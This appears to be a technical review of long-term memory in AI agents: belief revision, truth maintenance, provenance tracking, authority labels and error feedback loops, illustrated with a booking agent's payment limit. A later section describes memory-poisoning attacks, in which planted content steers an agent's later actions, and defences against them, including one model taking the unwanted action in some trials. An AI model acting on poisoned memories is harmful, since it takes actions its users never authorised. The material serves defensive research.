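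Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, studied this with Spot, a four-legged robot that remembers where it has seen objects. When Spot returned to look for them, its vision model missed the object in 21 of 63 images where a person could see it. The model missed a blue chair in 10 of 15 images but never an orange traffic cone. Looking again from nearly the same place seldom helped, since 36 of 40 repeat visits gave the same result as the visit before.

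Shrote and colleagues then removed the objects and sent the robot back. From three positions, it failed to see the chair six times out of six, as it had when the chair was there, so counting failed sightings cannot show whether the chair is gone. Across eight remembered positions, discarding a memory after one to three misses would have kept only three of the memories that were still correct.

They therefore stopped asking the robot to decide whether the object was gone. Each memory has one of three states that determine whether the robot may travel straight to the remembered place:

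- "Verified active" memories can serve as destinations.
- "Suspect" memories have failed one check and can no longer do so.
- "Dormant untrusted" memories have failed again from a clearly different position, at least half a metre away or turned by 20 degrees.

The robot keeps a memory's original images in every state, and a clear new sighting makes the memory active again. After a stool was removed and one check for it failed, a version that didn't save failed checks between tasks chose the old location again from all three starting points, while the version that saved memory states between tasks chose a new area to explore each time. These trials show that the robot's decisions changed, but not that its searches became faster, because all three followed from the same failed check and a person steered the robot on long routes.

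The payment limit poses the same problem. If the workers send a total of 40 requests a minute through a quiet July, the provider accepts them all whether the limit is 100 or 60, so the agent can't learn from weeks of successful payments which figure is current. It would learn more from the account page or from testing a rate between the two figures. If the page doesn't load, the agent can treat the March figure as suspect, keep the note and the email it came from, and hold the workers to a lower rate until it finds out.

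## What should happen to conclusions when a belief beneath them fails?

The agent inferred from the March limit that two workers at 50 requests a minute are safe, and marking the limit as suspect does not change the note that records this conclusion. If the agent had also recorded what the conclusion depends on, a program could find the note as soon as the limit changed. Computer scientists built such programs, called truth maintenance systems, in the 1970s and 1980s. Several memory systems from 2026 apply the same idea to notes in ordinary language, where it is often unclear which notes depend on which.

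### Beliefs with recorded reasons

A truth maintenance system works alongside a reasoning program. For each inference, the program sends it a justification, which lists the beliefs that the inference used. The system stores these justifications and uses them to work out which beliefs are currently supported. It treats each statement as a symbol, without using what it means.

Jon Doyle's 1979 system labels every belief either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). A belief is in if it has at least one valid justification. Each justification has two lists, and it is valid when everything on the first list is in and everything on the second is out. The justification for believing that the limit is 100 could have the March email on its first list and "the provider has announced a newer limit" on its second. The justification for believing that two workers are safe would list that the limit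 is 100, that each worker sends 50, and that no other program uses the account.

When the June notice arrives, the agent records that the provider has announced a newer limit. It therefore drops its belief that the limit is 100, along with the belief that the workers are safe, which depended on it. The agent no longer has a reason to think the workers are safe, but it has not concluded that they are unsafe.

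Suppose that in May the provider had also promised never to refuse the first 50 requests a minute from any key. Each worker has its own key, so the promise gives the conclusion a second justification that doesn't depend on the general limit. In June the first justification fails, but the second is still valid, so the belief stays in. Doyle's system does not accept circular support, so a plan to run both workers at full speed can't justify the belief that this is safe if the plan itself depends on that belief.

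De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, attaches to each belief the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Four assumptions matter here:

- *A*: the figure in the March email, 100, is current.
- *B*: no other program uses the account.
- *C*: the provider keeps its promise about each key.
- *D*: the June notice is genuine, so the limit is 60.

If the agent treats the workers' keys and speeds as known facts, the label of "two workers are safe" is {{*A*, *B*}, {*C*}}. The conclusion holds if *A* and *B* are both true, or if *C* is. The label omits {*A*, *B*, *C*} because a smaller set is enough. *A* and *D* contradict each other, so the system records {*A*, *D*} as a "nogood", a combination it must avoid. To test the conclusion, the system checks whether the agent currently assumes everything in at least one of the label's sets.

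| Situation | Doyle's system | De Kleer's system |
|---|---|---|
| March | In | Holds, because {*A*, *B*} lies within {*A*, *B*} |
| After the notice, without the promise | Out | Does not hold, because {*A*, *B*} does not lie within {*B*, *D*} |
| After the notice, with the promise | In | Holds, because {*C*} lies within {*B*, *C*, *D*} |

The two systems differ more when the agent doubts the notice. Doyle's keeps one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so the agent has to choose between 100 and 60 before it can see what follows. De Kleer's lets the agent compare both possibilities and look for a speed that is safe under either. If the notice turns out to be forged, the agent can go back to {*A*, *B*}, and the old conclusion holds again without a new calculation. The drawback is that *n* assumptions can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a million for 20 assumptions. De Kleer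 accepts that the method doesn't suit every task and takes extra work when a program needs only one solution.

Neither system can use a justification that the reasoning program never reported. An agent that simply writes down its conclusions in sentences reports none.

### How PACMI treats written notes

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, present their design as a truth maintenance system for memories in natural language. It stores notes in a graph with typed links. A "supports" link runs from a note to a claim based on it, and a "used-by" link runs from a claim to a decision that used it. In the payment case, the limit of 100 supports the claim that two workers are safe. If the agent set both workers to full speed in April because of that claim, a used-by link would connect the claim to that decision.

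When the June notice arrives, PACMI would handle it as follows:

1. It adds the notice to the graph and selects up to six older notes that resemble it in meaning, wording and subject.
2. A language model classifies the notice's relation to each note as a duplicate, refinement, update, contradiction, compatible at a different time, or unrelated. Fixed rules then correct some of these answers. Only an update or a contradiction makes a note directly outdated, and notes that rest on other notes wait for the next step.
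3. The old limit becomes "superseded". PACMI follows the links from it, marking the claim it supports as "needs verification" and the decision that used the claim as "historical only". If several paths reach one note, the strongest mark applies.
4. When someone asks a question, PACMI ranks notes by their similarity to it, adjusted for their state and for smaller factors such as recency. The five highest-ranked notes go to the model that answers.
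5. A language model checks whether the question assumes a superseded fact. If it does, the answering model receives the old and current facts, with an instruction to correct the assumption first.

The table shows how each state changes a note's ranking score.

| State | Payment example | Question about the present | Question about the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The limit is 60 | +0.12 | +0.04 |
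| Needs verification | Two workers at 50 are safe | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Historical only | The April decision to run both at full speed | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| Superseded | The limit is 100 | −0.22 | +0.12 |

PACMI's published algorithm does not check whether a conclusion has a second justification, so it would mark the claim about the workers for verification even if the provider's promise still supported it. The "historical only" state also suits some decisions poorly. The workers would still be running at the speed the agent chose in April, so the agent would need to revise that decision as well as marking it "historical only".

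### What PACMI's test measured

The researchers wrote 100 cases, each with six old notes, one new piece of evidence and three questions. One question is about the present, one is based on an outdated fact, and one is about the past. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for PACMI and five simpler systems, including adaptations of CUPMem and of A-MEM, which links related notes.

| System | Present | Outdated premise | Past | All 300 questions |
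|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACMI | 100 | 97 | 100 | 99.0 |
| A-MEM adaptation | 100 | 71 | 100 | 90.3 |
| CUPMem adaptation | 97 | 43 | 100 | 80.0 |
| Similarity search with a preference for recent notes | 100 | 39 | 95 | 78.0 |
| Similarity search | 95 | 28 | 100 | 74.3 |
| A model that rewrites old notes | 100 | 47 | 42 | 63.0 |

PACMI made 3 errors and the A-MEM adaptation made 29, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The entire difference came from questions with outdated premises, where PACMI did well mostly because of step 5, the premise check. Without the check, PACMI answered only half of these questions correctly, and its overall score fell to 83.3%, below that of the A-MEM adaptation. The check needs up to one extra model call per question. The same model wrote and graded the answers, which could have favoured some kinds of answer.

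Following the links made less difference to the answers. When the researchers switched off that part of step 3, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). There were only six old notes and room for five records, so the answering model nearly always received the new evidence anyway. Following links might matter more in a store with thousands of notes, where the evidence and the affected conclusion may never appear together.

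The most important limitation, which Wang and colleagues state themselves, is that annotators supplied the links between the old notes. All the cases also had the same chain of three notes, and the correct states followed directly from it. PACMI found every affected note, which shows that the software follows links correctly but not that an agent can find those links. No case included a dependent note that should have stayed valid, so the test could not show whether PACMI withdraws too many notes.

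### Finding the links

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* tests StateGraph, a system that infers links between records in an agent's history. It first collects pairs of records that might be connected, using clues such as the word "because", a shared event, or a tool call that took one record as its input. A language model then classifies each pair by whether the second record would still hold if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. If the second would no longer hold, the link is strict. If the first record only contributes to the second, the link is weak, and if it makes no difference, there is no link.

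The test had 50 constructed cases. The initial search found only 62.5% of the true links, so the model could not consider the rest. The final set of links had an F1 score of 61.7%. StateGraph nevertheless scored 79.5% at identifying which conclusions to withdraw, compared with 64.3% for a rebuilt CUPMem. The link and withdrawal scores can differ because a missing or false link affects the withdrawal score only when it changes a record's status. On chains of three or more links, StateGraph led 75.1% to 49.1%, but there were only ten such cases. The number of runs combined in each score was not recorded.

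An agent's logs can mislead about which beliefs a conclusion depends on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. For example, a log may show that the booking agent read the request limit before correcting a customer's address, but the address doesn't depend on the limit.

An agent can avoid some of this guesswork by recording which beliefs a conclusion depends on when it reaches that conclusion. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a system called Tether and a simulated assistant that publishes items such as software libraries and datasets. In one example, a library that uses a model signed with a particular key passes verification. Many sessions later, a user mentions that the key has been revoked but doesn't name the library. A search for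 the library then finds its old passing verdict and nothing about the key.

Tether stores each verdict with links to the exact items it depends on. When the assistant later retrieves the verdict, ordinary code follows these links through the whole store. If anything the verdict depends on has failed, the assistant sees the verdict as unsettled and can run the verification again. The simulation included 1,364 requests to publish an item that no longer passed verification because something it depended on had failed. An assistant with the same kind of memory but no links published 844 of these items. The assistant with Tether published 4, and made 37% fewer checks than an assistant that verified everything.

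These results depend on recording almost every link. In the main test, the messages that asked for verification also stated what each item rested on, and the model recorded 99.8% of the links. A separate test varied the timing:

| When the user stated the relation | Links recorded | Items published despite a failure beneath them |
|---|---|---|
| With the request for verification | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% |
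| In a later session | 65.8% | 22.1% |

Across these conditions, the assistant published 1 of 370 failing items when the chain of links was complete, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. In the main test, replacing both the model that writes the memory and the acting model with the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B raised the share of failing items published to 30%, because the smaller model had missed links or failures when writing the memory.

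All the relations appeared explicitly in the text, so the experiment does not show how well Tether would handle unstated ones. In March, the booking agent has the email and its own calculation available, and could easily link the conclusion to the limit. It would be more likely to miss the assumption that no other program uses the account, because nobody has mentioned any other program.

PACMI, StateGraph and Tether share a lead author, Yiqi Wang, and each was tested on cases its own developers designed. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies.

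### Withdrawing too little or too much

StateGraph withdraws a conclusion only if a strict link fails and no independent support remains. If a weak link fails without other support, it marks the conclusion as uncertain. The researchers removed parts of this procedure one at a time:

| Version | Valid records wrongly withdrawn | Failed conclusions left standing |
|---|---|---|
| Full StateGraph | 5.2% | 10.8% |
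| No test of whether each link is real | 19.0% | 13.0% |
| No check for a second support | 21.0% | 10.0% |
| Every linked conclusion marked as stale | 25.0% | 9.5% |
| No spread along links | 7.0% | 58.0% |

When a belief's failure was not passed on to the conclusions that depended on it, most failed conclusions stayed in use. Marking every linked conclusion as stale caught slightly more failures than the full system, but it wrongly withdrew almost five times the share of valid records. Checking whether a conclusion has a second support also appears valuable, although only four cases were designed to test this.

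Whether missing links or false links are worse depends on how much work a check takes. When Wang and colleagues randomly removed 10% of Tether's links, the assistant published 10.5% of the items that had a failure beneath them. Adding false links equal to 20% of the real ones did not reduce safety, but it doubled the number of checks on unaffected items, from 0.15 to 0.30 per item. A simpler method that withdrew every earlier passing verdict after any failure was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks. The number of extra checks would grow if failures kept arriving, because the assistant would soon be checking nearly everything.

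Failed payments would be worse for the booking agent than slow workers, so it should accept withdrawing some conclusions that are still sound. It should perhaps not accept this for a note about how a colleague likes reports formatted. If an agent can't check whether a conclusion still holds, withdrawing a sound one may also force it to stop useful work.

### Deleting failed records or keeping them

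Deleting outdated statements keeps them out of later searches but also removes the answers to questions about the past. In PACMI's test, the model that rewrote old notes got 58 of the 100 historical questions wrong. In one case, it changed a user's recorded profession from accountant to data scientist, then could not identify the user's earlier profession.

Another version of PACMI kept the old records but hid them from every search. Outdated or affected records fell from 34% to 20% of those retrieved for other questions. Accuracy on questions about the present didn't change, but accuracy on historical questions fell from 100% to 36%. The better compromise is to keep the records, rank them low for questions about the present, and make them easy to find for historical ones.

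An agent may also need an old conclusion again. De Kleer warns against deleting a statement that currently has no valid support, because a later justification could restore it. If the June notice turned out to be forged, the booking agent could restore its March conclusion from the email and the original links. If it had deleted them, it would have to find the email again and repeat the reasoning.

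Tether makes such reversals easier by leaving the stored verdict unchanged and working out its status each time someone reads it. When a version of Tether instead saved withdrawn verdicts as unsettled, the share of items published despite a failure in something they depended on rose from 0.3% to 2.0%. The model that updated the memory later read values that no user or tool had stated, and it left more failed items marked as passing.

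Privacy is still a good reason to delete some records. Links between beliefs and the conclusions drawn from them are useful here too, because a conclusion can reveal a fact that the user wanted removed. For example, if a user asks an assistant to forget a medical condition, the assistant should also find the dietary plans it derived from that condition.

### When a withdrawn conclusion becomes an open question

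Withdrawing a conclusion doesn't always leave an open question. If the booking agent already knows that the provider counts requests per account, it can redo the calculation with the new limit. StateGraph marks this case "needs recompute", a separate status from "uncertain". If the provider's promise still supports the conclusion, the agent doesn't need to recalculate.

If the calculation needs information the agent doesn't have, the agent should record what is missing as an open question, rather than the withdrawn sentence. Here it should reopen the question of how the provider counts, or give that question higher priority.

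Opening a question after every withdrawal would produce the flood of questions that Olsson and Westlund's rule allows. Tether avoids this by leaving a verdict unsettled until someone asks to publish the item, which is when the answer matters. Waiting would not work for the payment workers, because they keep sending requests without consulting the memory. The agent should open a question immediately if a continuing or scheduled action depends on the withdrawn conclusion, and otherwise wait until a task needs the answer.

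An open question can also carry unfinished repairs into the next revision. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) proposes that each revision cover both the changed sources and the checks that failed last time. With the failed checks retained, the language model GLM completed the same repairs with fewer calls, but the extra opportunities to revise sometimes led DeepSeek to spread an earlier error.

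## What does a record of a memory's source achieve?

A provenance record links a conclusion back to the request limit it rests on, and the limit back to the provider's email. It can also record who wrote the source, when the agent read it, what the agent did with it (such as copying, summarising or calculating) and any later edits. An agent can use the record to check a claim against its source, to decide which actions it may take based on the claim, and to trace what was affected if the source proves false.

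### Entities, activities and agents

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published a general model of provenance called PROV. Wang and colleagues drew on it for their survey of how agents record evidence. In PROV, an entity is a thing with a history, such as an email or a note. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent, in PROV's sense, is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. Named relations connect them:

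| PROV relation | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| wasAttributedTo | The March email | The payment provider |
| used | The session in which the agent read its mail | The March email |
| wasGeneratedBy | The note "the limit is 100" | That session |
| wasDerivedFrom | The note "the limit is 100" | The March email |
| wasDerivedFrom | The note "two workers are safe" | The note "the limit is 100" |
| wasAssociatedWith | That session | The booking agent |
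| actedOnBehalfOf | The booking agent | The company |

When the agent corrects the limit in June, PROV represents the corrected note as a new entity that revises the old one, which preserves the note's history.

The agent checks the note about the workers by following the links back to the email and reading it. It then looks at who sent the email to decide what the sender has the authority to approve. The provider can set its own request limit, but it can't approve a more expensive plan on the company's behalf. If the email turns out to be a forgery, the agent follows the links in the other direction to find both notes and any later session that used them, such as the one in April that set the workers to full speed.

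A derivation link doesn't show that the source supports the note, since a model can base a claim on a passage that doesn't support it. Wang and colleagues also classify links by how a system produced them, which matters because a link that software logged automatically deserves more trust than one a model guessed afterwards.

### How a guess becomes a fact

Suppose the figure of 100 had come from a colleague instead of the provider. Repeated consolidation could change it like this:

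1. Chat message: "I think the limit may be 100, but check with the provider."
2. Note after the session: "A colleague thinks the limit may be 100."
3. Weekly summary: "According to a colleague, the limit is 100."
4. Monthly summary: "The limit is 100."

Each version is a reasonable summary of the one before. *FACTWASH* (2026) describes software that compares a memory with the conversation it came from and checks for seven kinds of loss. The examples here apply these kinds to the payment case.

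| What goes missing | In the conversation | In the memory |
|---|---|---|
| A denial | "The limit is no longer 100." | "The limit is 100." |
| A condition | "If we keep the standard plan, the limit is 100." | "The limit is 100." |
| A hedge | "The limit may be 100." | "The limit is 100." |
| The speaker | "A colleague gave the limit as 100." | "The limit is 100." |
| A date | "In March the limit was 100." | "The limit is 100." |
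| The inputs to a conclusion | "Two workers at 50 make 100, so they are within the limit." | "The workers are within the limit." |
| Part of a total | "The workers send 50 and 30 and a report sends 20, so 100 in all." | "The workers send 50 and 30, so 100 in all." |

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested how such changes affect an agent's decisions. Mem0 and another memory product, LangMem, always turned remarks such as "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" into flat statements that Alice had administrator access, while a store that kept the original words never did. Kwon then gave five models the same false claim about Alice in different wordings and asked them to decide on access requests. When the claim was worded as a fact, every model wrongly granted access in 81% of cases. Adding "a user states" made a clear difference to only one model, whose rate fell to 47%. With "a user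 thinks", the rate was zero for all five.

The models therefore responded much more to how confident the wording was than to where the claim came from. But most models treated the hedge "reportedly" like a plain statement. Tagging Mem0's stored record as "unverified" still left wrong approvals at between 28% and 52%, down from 72%. An instruction to distrust the memory stopped the errors, but the models then passed every decision to a person, even when the memory was correct. When three of the models could also consult a staff directory, they decided every case correctly. However, the directory in this test was always right, and the scenarios were few and hand-built. For the booking agent, the equivalent of the directory would be the provider's account page.

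How an agent records its doubt about a claim affects whether the doubt survives when its notes are compressed. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) compared a remark in brackets, such as "the limit is 100 (a colleague, unverified)", with the same information in labelled fields for the claim, source, certainty and date. Models compressed eight notes into 25 or 12 words. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived in 30.3% of cases with labelled fields and 14.4% with brackets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it survived in 56.1% and 40.8%. Padding the bracketed remark with extra words did not help, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

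These length limits are severe, but even with labels, Haiku dropped the doubt or the whole claim more than two-thirds of the time. A memory system can avoid this by storing the source and date outside the text that the model rewrites and using ordinary code to copy them to the new record.

### One email in three notes

After reading the March email, the booking agent might write a note about the limit, then repeat the figure in a weekly summary and in a plan for the workers. In July a search returns all three, and they look like three sources that agree. If the agent counts the sources they name, it may still get three, because the plan could cite the summary, the summary the note, and the note the email. The agent has to follow each chain to its start to see that all three came from the email.

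*When Not to Write Memory* compared ways of accepting memories, using 120 candidates from a project's logs that people had labelled as safe or unsafe to store. When a system counted distinct sources, 40.0% of the memories it accepted were unsafe. A second system, which grouped reports that shared a source, a prompt or a tool, reduced that share to 3.2%, but it sent 69% of the candidates to people for review and accepted only 45% of the safe ones by itself. A simpler rule, which sent every candidate without independent support to a person, had a similar error rate (3.3%) and sent fewer candidates for review (49%).

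Many systems have no record of these chains. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested rules for accepting claims into a store that six agents shared. The rules had no access to the true chains. One rule required two sources and counted near-identical texts as one source. Depending on the model, it accepted 12% to 31% of false claims but only 5% to 13% of true ones. Many true facts, such as the request limit, have only one source, so a rule like this can exclude them.

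A rule that accepted claims only from sources labelled authoritative did better. With this rule, a model that later answered questions from the store repeated a false claim in 6% to 9% of tests and answered correctly in 58% to 65%. This result depends on the labels being right. None of the rules consistently kept out false claims when the tests included reworded copies and copies labelled authoritative. If the store held a false belief and nothing that contradicted it, the answering model repeated that belief in 97% to 99% of cases.

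### What a memory may authorise

Even a true claim can come from someone with no right to decide the matter. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe "authority collapse", in which consolidation keeps a claim but loses the limits on what its source could authorise. For example, an agent may store "the user lives in Seattle" whether the user said so or someone else's document did. The agent may then update the user's profile in either case, although only the user's own statement could justify that.

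Zhan and colleagues' benchmark contains 350 pairs of customer-service histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same task, but in one the user states the claim directly, and in the other it comes from a source that can't authorise the task. They combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing products, with each of seven language models. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the remaining one stored none of the unauthorised claims.

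On average, the systems left out 74.0% of the unauthorised claims, stored 8.2% with their limits intact, and stored 17.8% as if the user had approved them. So about two-thirds of the claims they kept had lost their limits. With the simplest instructions, telling the models which claim to keep raised the share stored as approved from 21.6% to 55.8%. Also asking them to preserve who made the claim and any doubt about it reduced the share to 9.9%, and the models kept almost as many claims.

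Zhan and colleagues then gave models a finished memory and watched whether they acted on it:

| What the model received | Acted without authority | Acted with authority |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and a general warning about unreliable memories | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
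| Both the source in the sentence and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The general warning made the models act less often but no more selectively. The labels let them refuse the unauthorised cases and still act on the authorised ones. In this test the labels were correct by design. In a further test of the whole process, a model identified the message behind each memory, and code assigned a label based on the message's author. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while authorised ones went from 139 to 140.

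The labels followed a simple policy that let a user's statement, but not a tool's output, authorise an action. The booking agent would need a more detailed policy, because the provider's emails reach it through a tool. The agent should accept such an email as evidence of the request limit, but not as permission to buy something.

### Keeping evidence apart from claims

An agent that loses track of where its memories came from can also miscount or merge facts. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "provenance-role collapse" for a memory that merges statements with different sources or roles, or treats several mentions of one thing as separate items. For example, if someone named Joanna mentions one screenplay at three stages of writing, an agent may report three screenplays.

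Their system, MemIR, stores verbatim passages, search cues (such as names and dates) and claims as separate kinds of record. Only a claim can serve as a fact, and each claim *x* has to cite at least one stored passage:

∅ ≠ sup(*x*) ⊆ *S*

Here sup(*x*) is the set of passages that *x* cites, and *S* is the set of all stored passages. When a search finds a passage or a cue, MemIR follows its links to related claims, and discards the passage or cue if it has no related claims. A colleague's question, "is the limit still 100?", could therefore help the booking agent find a claim about the limit, but could not itself be used as a claim.

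MemIR averaged 48.3 out of 100 on a version of BEAM with 100,000-token histories, and the next best system scored 40.7. MemIR also led on resolving contradictions (32.3 against 20.6) and abstention (37.5 against 25.0), though these scores are still low. The judging model gave some other systems higher marks on LoCoMo questions that combine several facts. Writing the extra records also takes more computation.

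MemIR's rule guarantees that a citation exists, but not that the cited passage supports the claim. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) shows how hard support is to check automatically. Of 391 memories, 78 had no support in the conversation or contradicted it. A Qwen model that compared each memory with its cited passages accepted 84.6% of these 78. This fell to 80.8% when the model saw more of the conversation, and to 76.9% with a more structured check, a difference that could be chance. The wider context helped more with valid memories whose citations were incomplete, raising the share the model accepted from 82.1% to 93.8%.

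### Lessons linked to past runs

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes WikiTrace, a system that waits to check a memory until the agent is about to use it. It is designed for agents that draw lessons from earlier tasks. Such an agent knows whether each task succeeded but not which of its actions made the difference, so some of its lessons are wrong. In one case, an agent had a stored rule that a household task was finished once an object lay beside a lit lamp. The record of the original run contradicted this rule, but the agent followed it and failed a task that it could solve without memory.

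Lee and colleagues examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared the runs and attributed 52% of the failures to a memory the agent had followed, most often a wrong one.

WikiTrace links each lesson to a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, and to the complete record of the run. The agent starts with all the lessons. It is instructed to open the linked records when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run, and again whenever an action fails. The table compares its scores on eight test suites with those of an agent without memory and an agent with the same lessons but no links.

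| Test suite | No memory | Lessons only | WikiTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 94.4 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 94.3 | 97.3 | 98.8 |
| ScienceWorld | 83.7 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| PlanCraft, familiar items | 72.3 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| PlanCraft, new items | 56.3 | 73.0 | 81.3 |
| τ³-bench, shop customer service | 86.8 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| AppWorld, familiar apps | 75.4 | 86.8 | 89.5 |
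| AppWorld, new apps | 72.7 | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| Average | 79.5 | 87.0 | 90.2 |

Most of the improvement over no memory came from the lessons, and the links added 3.2 points. The links also reduced failures on tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, from 6.5% with lessons alone to 4.5% with WikiTrace. The agent failed 9.7% of these tasks when run again without memory, so some failures are ordinary variation. WikiTrace cost 1.17 times as much per task as lessons alone.

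The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the links, because only WikiTrace's agent had instructions to check its lessons. In the three text-based benchmarks, that agent scored higher than the other even in runs where it opened no linked record, and it reported using fewer lessons in those runs. The instructions may have made it more selective. But its lead was largest, at 17.3 points, when it met an obstacle and looked up a specific fact in an earlier run, which the other agent could not do. The memories came from at most 54 runs per benchmark, so all the lessons fitted into the agent's first message. With a larger store, the agent would have to search for lessons and could miss the relevant one.

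Lee and colleagues caution that a link lets an agent check a lesson against its source but does not show that the lesson is true. In July the booking agent could follow the link from its note to the March email and confirm that it had copied the figure correctly, but the email would still give the limit as 100.

### Defending a store against poisoning

Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in an agent's memory store so that it affects later behaviour. If an agent forgets everything after each task, such content can influence only the current task, and a filter on the agent's input may catch it. Ding and colleagues explain that in a lasting store, the harm may appear long after the session in which the content entered, when nothing in the current input looks wrong. By then the agent may also have repeated the content in its own notes.

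One defence is to have each user, agent or tool sign what it writes with a private cryptographic key. Others can then confirm who wrote an entry. But when an agent summarises an untrusted web page, the agent signs the summary, which then looks like its own work. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, therefore combine signatures with a derivation graph. Each entry lists its "parents", the entries that were in the model's context when it wrote the new one, and gives each link a weight *w* for how much that parent influenced the result. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted content to 3 for external content, and a new entry *c* gets its level from its parents *p*:

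trust(*c*) = max {trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*}

The threshold *τ* excludes weak influences. Higher numbers mean less trust, so the entry takes the level of its least trusted strong parent. If the booking agent combines a user's note (0) with a forum post (3), the summary gets a 3. The agent can still use the summary to answer a question. Before a sensitive action, such as sending money, a separate check traces the ancestry of the memories behind it and can block the action or prompt the user.

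In a simulation of three kinds of memory poisoning, all three succeeded without a defence. Signatures alone stopped one, and the full MemLineage system stopped all three while still allowing four kinds of harmless task. Withholding all memories also stopped the poisoning, but it prevented all four harmless tasks. In a small test with a real model, GPT-5.3-Codex took the unwanted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

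Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries took about 0.7, both negligible compared with a call to a language model. These times exclude estimating the weights, which a second model can do with an extra call for each entry. Giving every retrieved entry full weight avoids those calls, but a harmless note may then become suspect because the agent happened to read a forum post at the same time.

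The main weakness is that MemLineage trusts a derived entry by default when it has no recorded parent. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on such entries, but it also blocked one of the four harmless tasks, in which a user had entered an instruction directly. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) criticises MemLineage's reliance on links judged by a model, and instead ties a record's authority to its origin. In that paper's own tests with three models, this approach stopped every unauthorised action. It also allowed all the legitimate actions whose history was inconclusive, while a strict version of the lineage approach blocked them all.

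### What a tamper-evident log can prove

MemLineage also records every entry in a log that reveals later changes. It computes a hash of each entry, a short code that would almost certainly be different if even one character changed. It then combines the hashes in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one code is left. Anyone who saved that final code can detect whether someone has altered an earlier entry. A deletion adds a marker with a reason and leaves the original hash in place, so an entry can't disappear unnoticed.

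*MutMem* (2026), which describes another signed memory system, notes that such logs are older than agent memory. But Wang and colleagues found that few of the agent systems they surveyed were reported to use one.

A hash depends only on the characters in a record, so a false sentence passes the check just as a true one does. If the booking agent stored a colleague's mistaken figure, the log would prove only that the figure hadn't changed since it was stored. In July, the log would still confirm that the March note gives the limit as 100. Its protection also depends on MemLineage's assumption that nobody has taken over the program that runs it or stolen the signing keys.

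If a record turns out to be wrong, the log can still help by ruling out a later change to the note as the cause. The agent can then look for the error in the source, in its own reading of the source, or in what has happened since. To check the request limit, the agent has to ask the provider.

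## How do memory errors grow over time?

Suppose the booking agent never asks. In July a colleague wants to know how many requests a minute the payment provider allows. The agent finds its March note, answers "100", and stores a summary of the conversation that repeats the figure. In August a search finds two records containing the figure, where in July it found only one. The agent uses them to write a plan for the autumn, which becomes the third record containing it.

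A memory error can grow through a loop in which the agent retrieves a false record, uses it in an answer or action, and stores the result as new evidence. Successful actions can also strengthen the error. For example, if an agent wrongly believes that a limit is 100 and every payment goes through during a quiet week, it may record that settings based on that limit worked well. This can happen even if nobody has deliberately added false records to the agent's memory.

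### Copying past solutions

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied the loop in agents that store each task with the solution they produced and later retrieve similar past tasks as examples. One agent writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on networked devices. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

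In all three agents, the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. It helps when the stored solution is right, but when the solution is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake and then stores it again.

To measure the harm, the researchers compared the driving agent with a copy whose memory had no errors. The copy retrieved the same past tasks, but with the correct path for each instead of the one the agent had planned, so any difference in performance had to come from errors in the stored solutions. The copy did better from the start. The gap widened during the run when the agent stored every task, or every task that a language model approved. When the agent stored only solutions that were close enough to the correct one, the gap closed, and the agent overtook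 the copy after about 2,000 tasks.

The table shows the success rates of all three agents under four policies for adding records.

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it kept a fixed set of examples) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
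| Tasks that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

All three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they added nothing, though the difference was tiny for network attacks. Storing only what a language model approved helped greatly with health records, but the driving agent did worse this way than with its fixed memory. The last row is close to a best case because the check against the correct answer stands in for a careful human reviewer.

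Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that the agent had retrieved several times, usually with poor results. With the strict check as the judge, this raised the three scores to 42.7%, 51.8% and 67.7%. With the language model as the judge, it lowered the driving score to 34.0% and the network score to 53.1%. An unreliable judge does harm both by letting in bad records and by deleting good ones.

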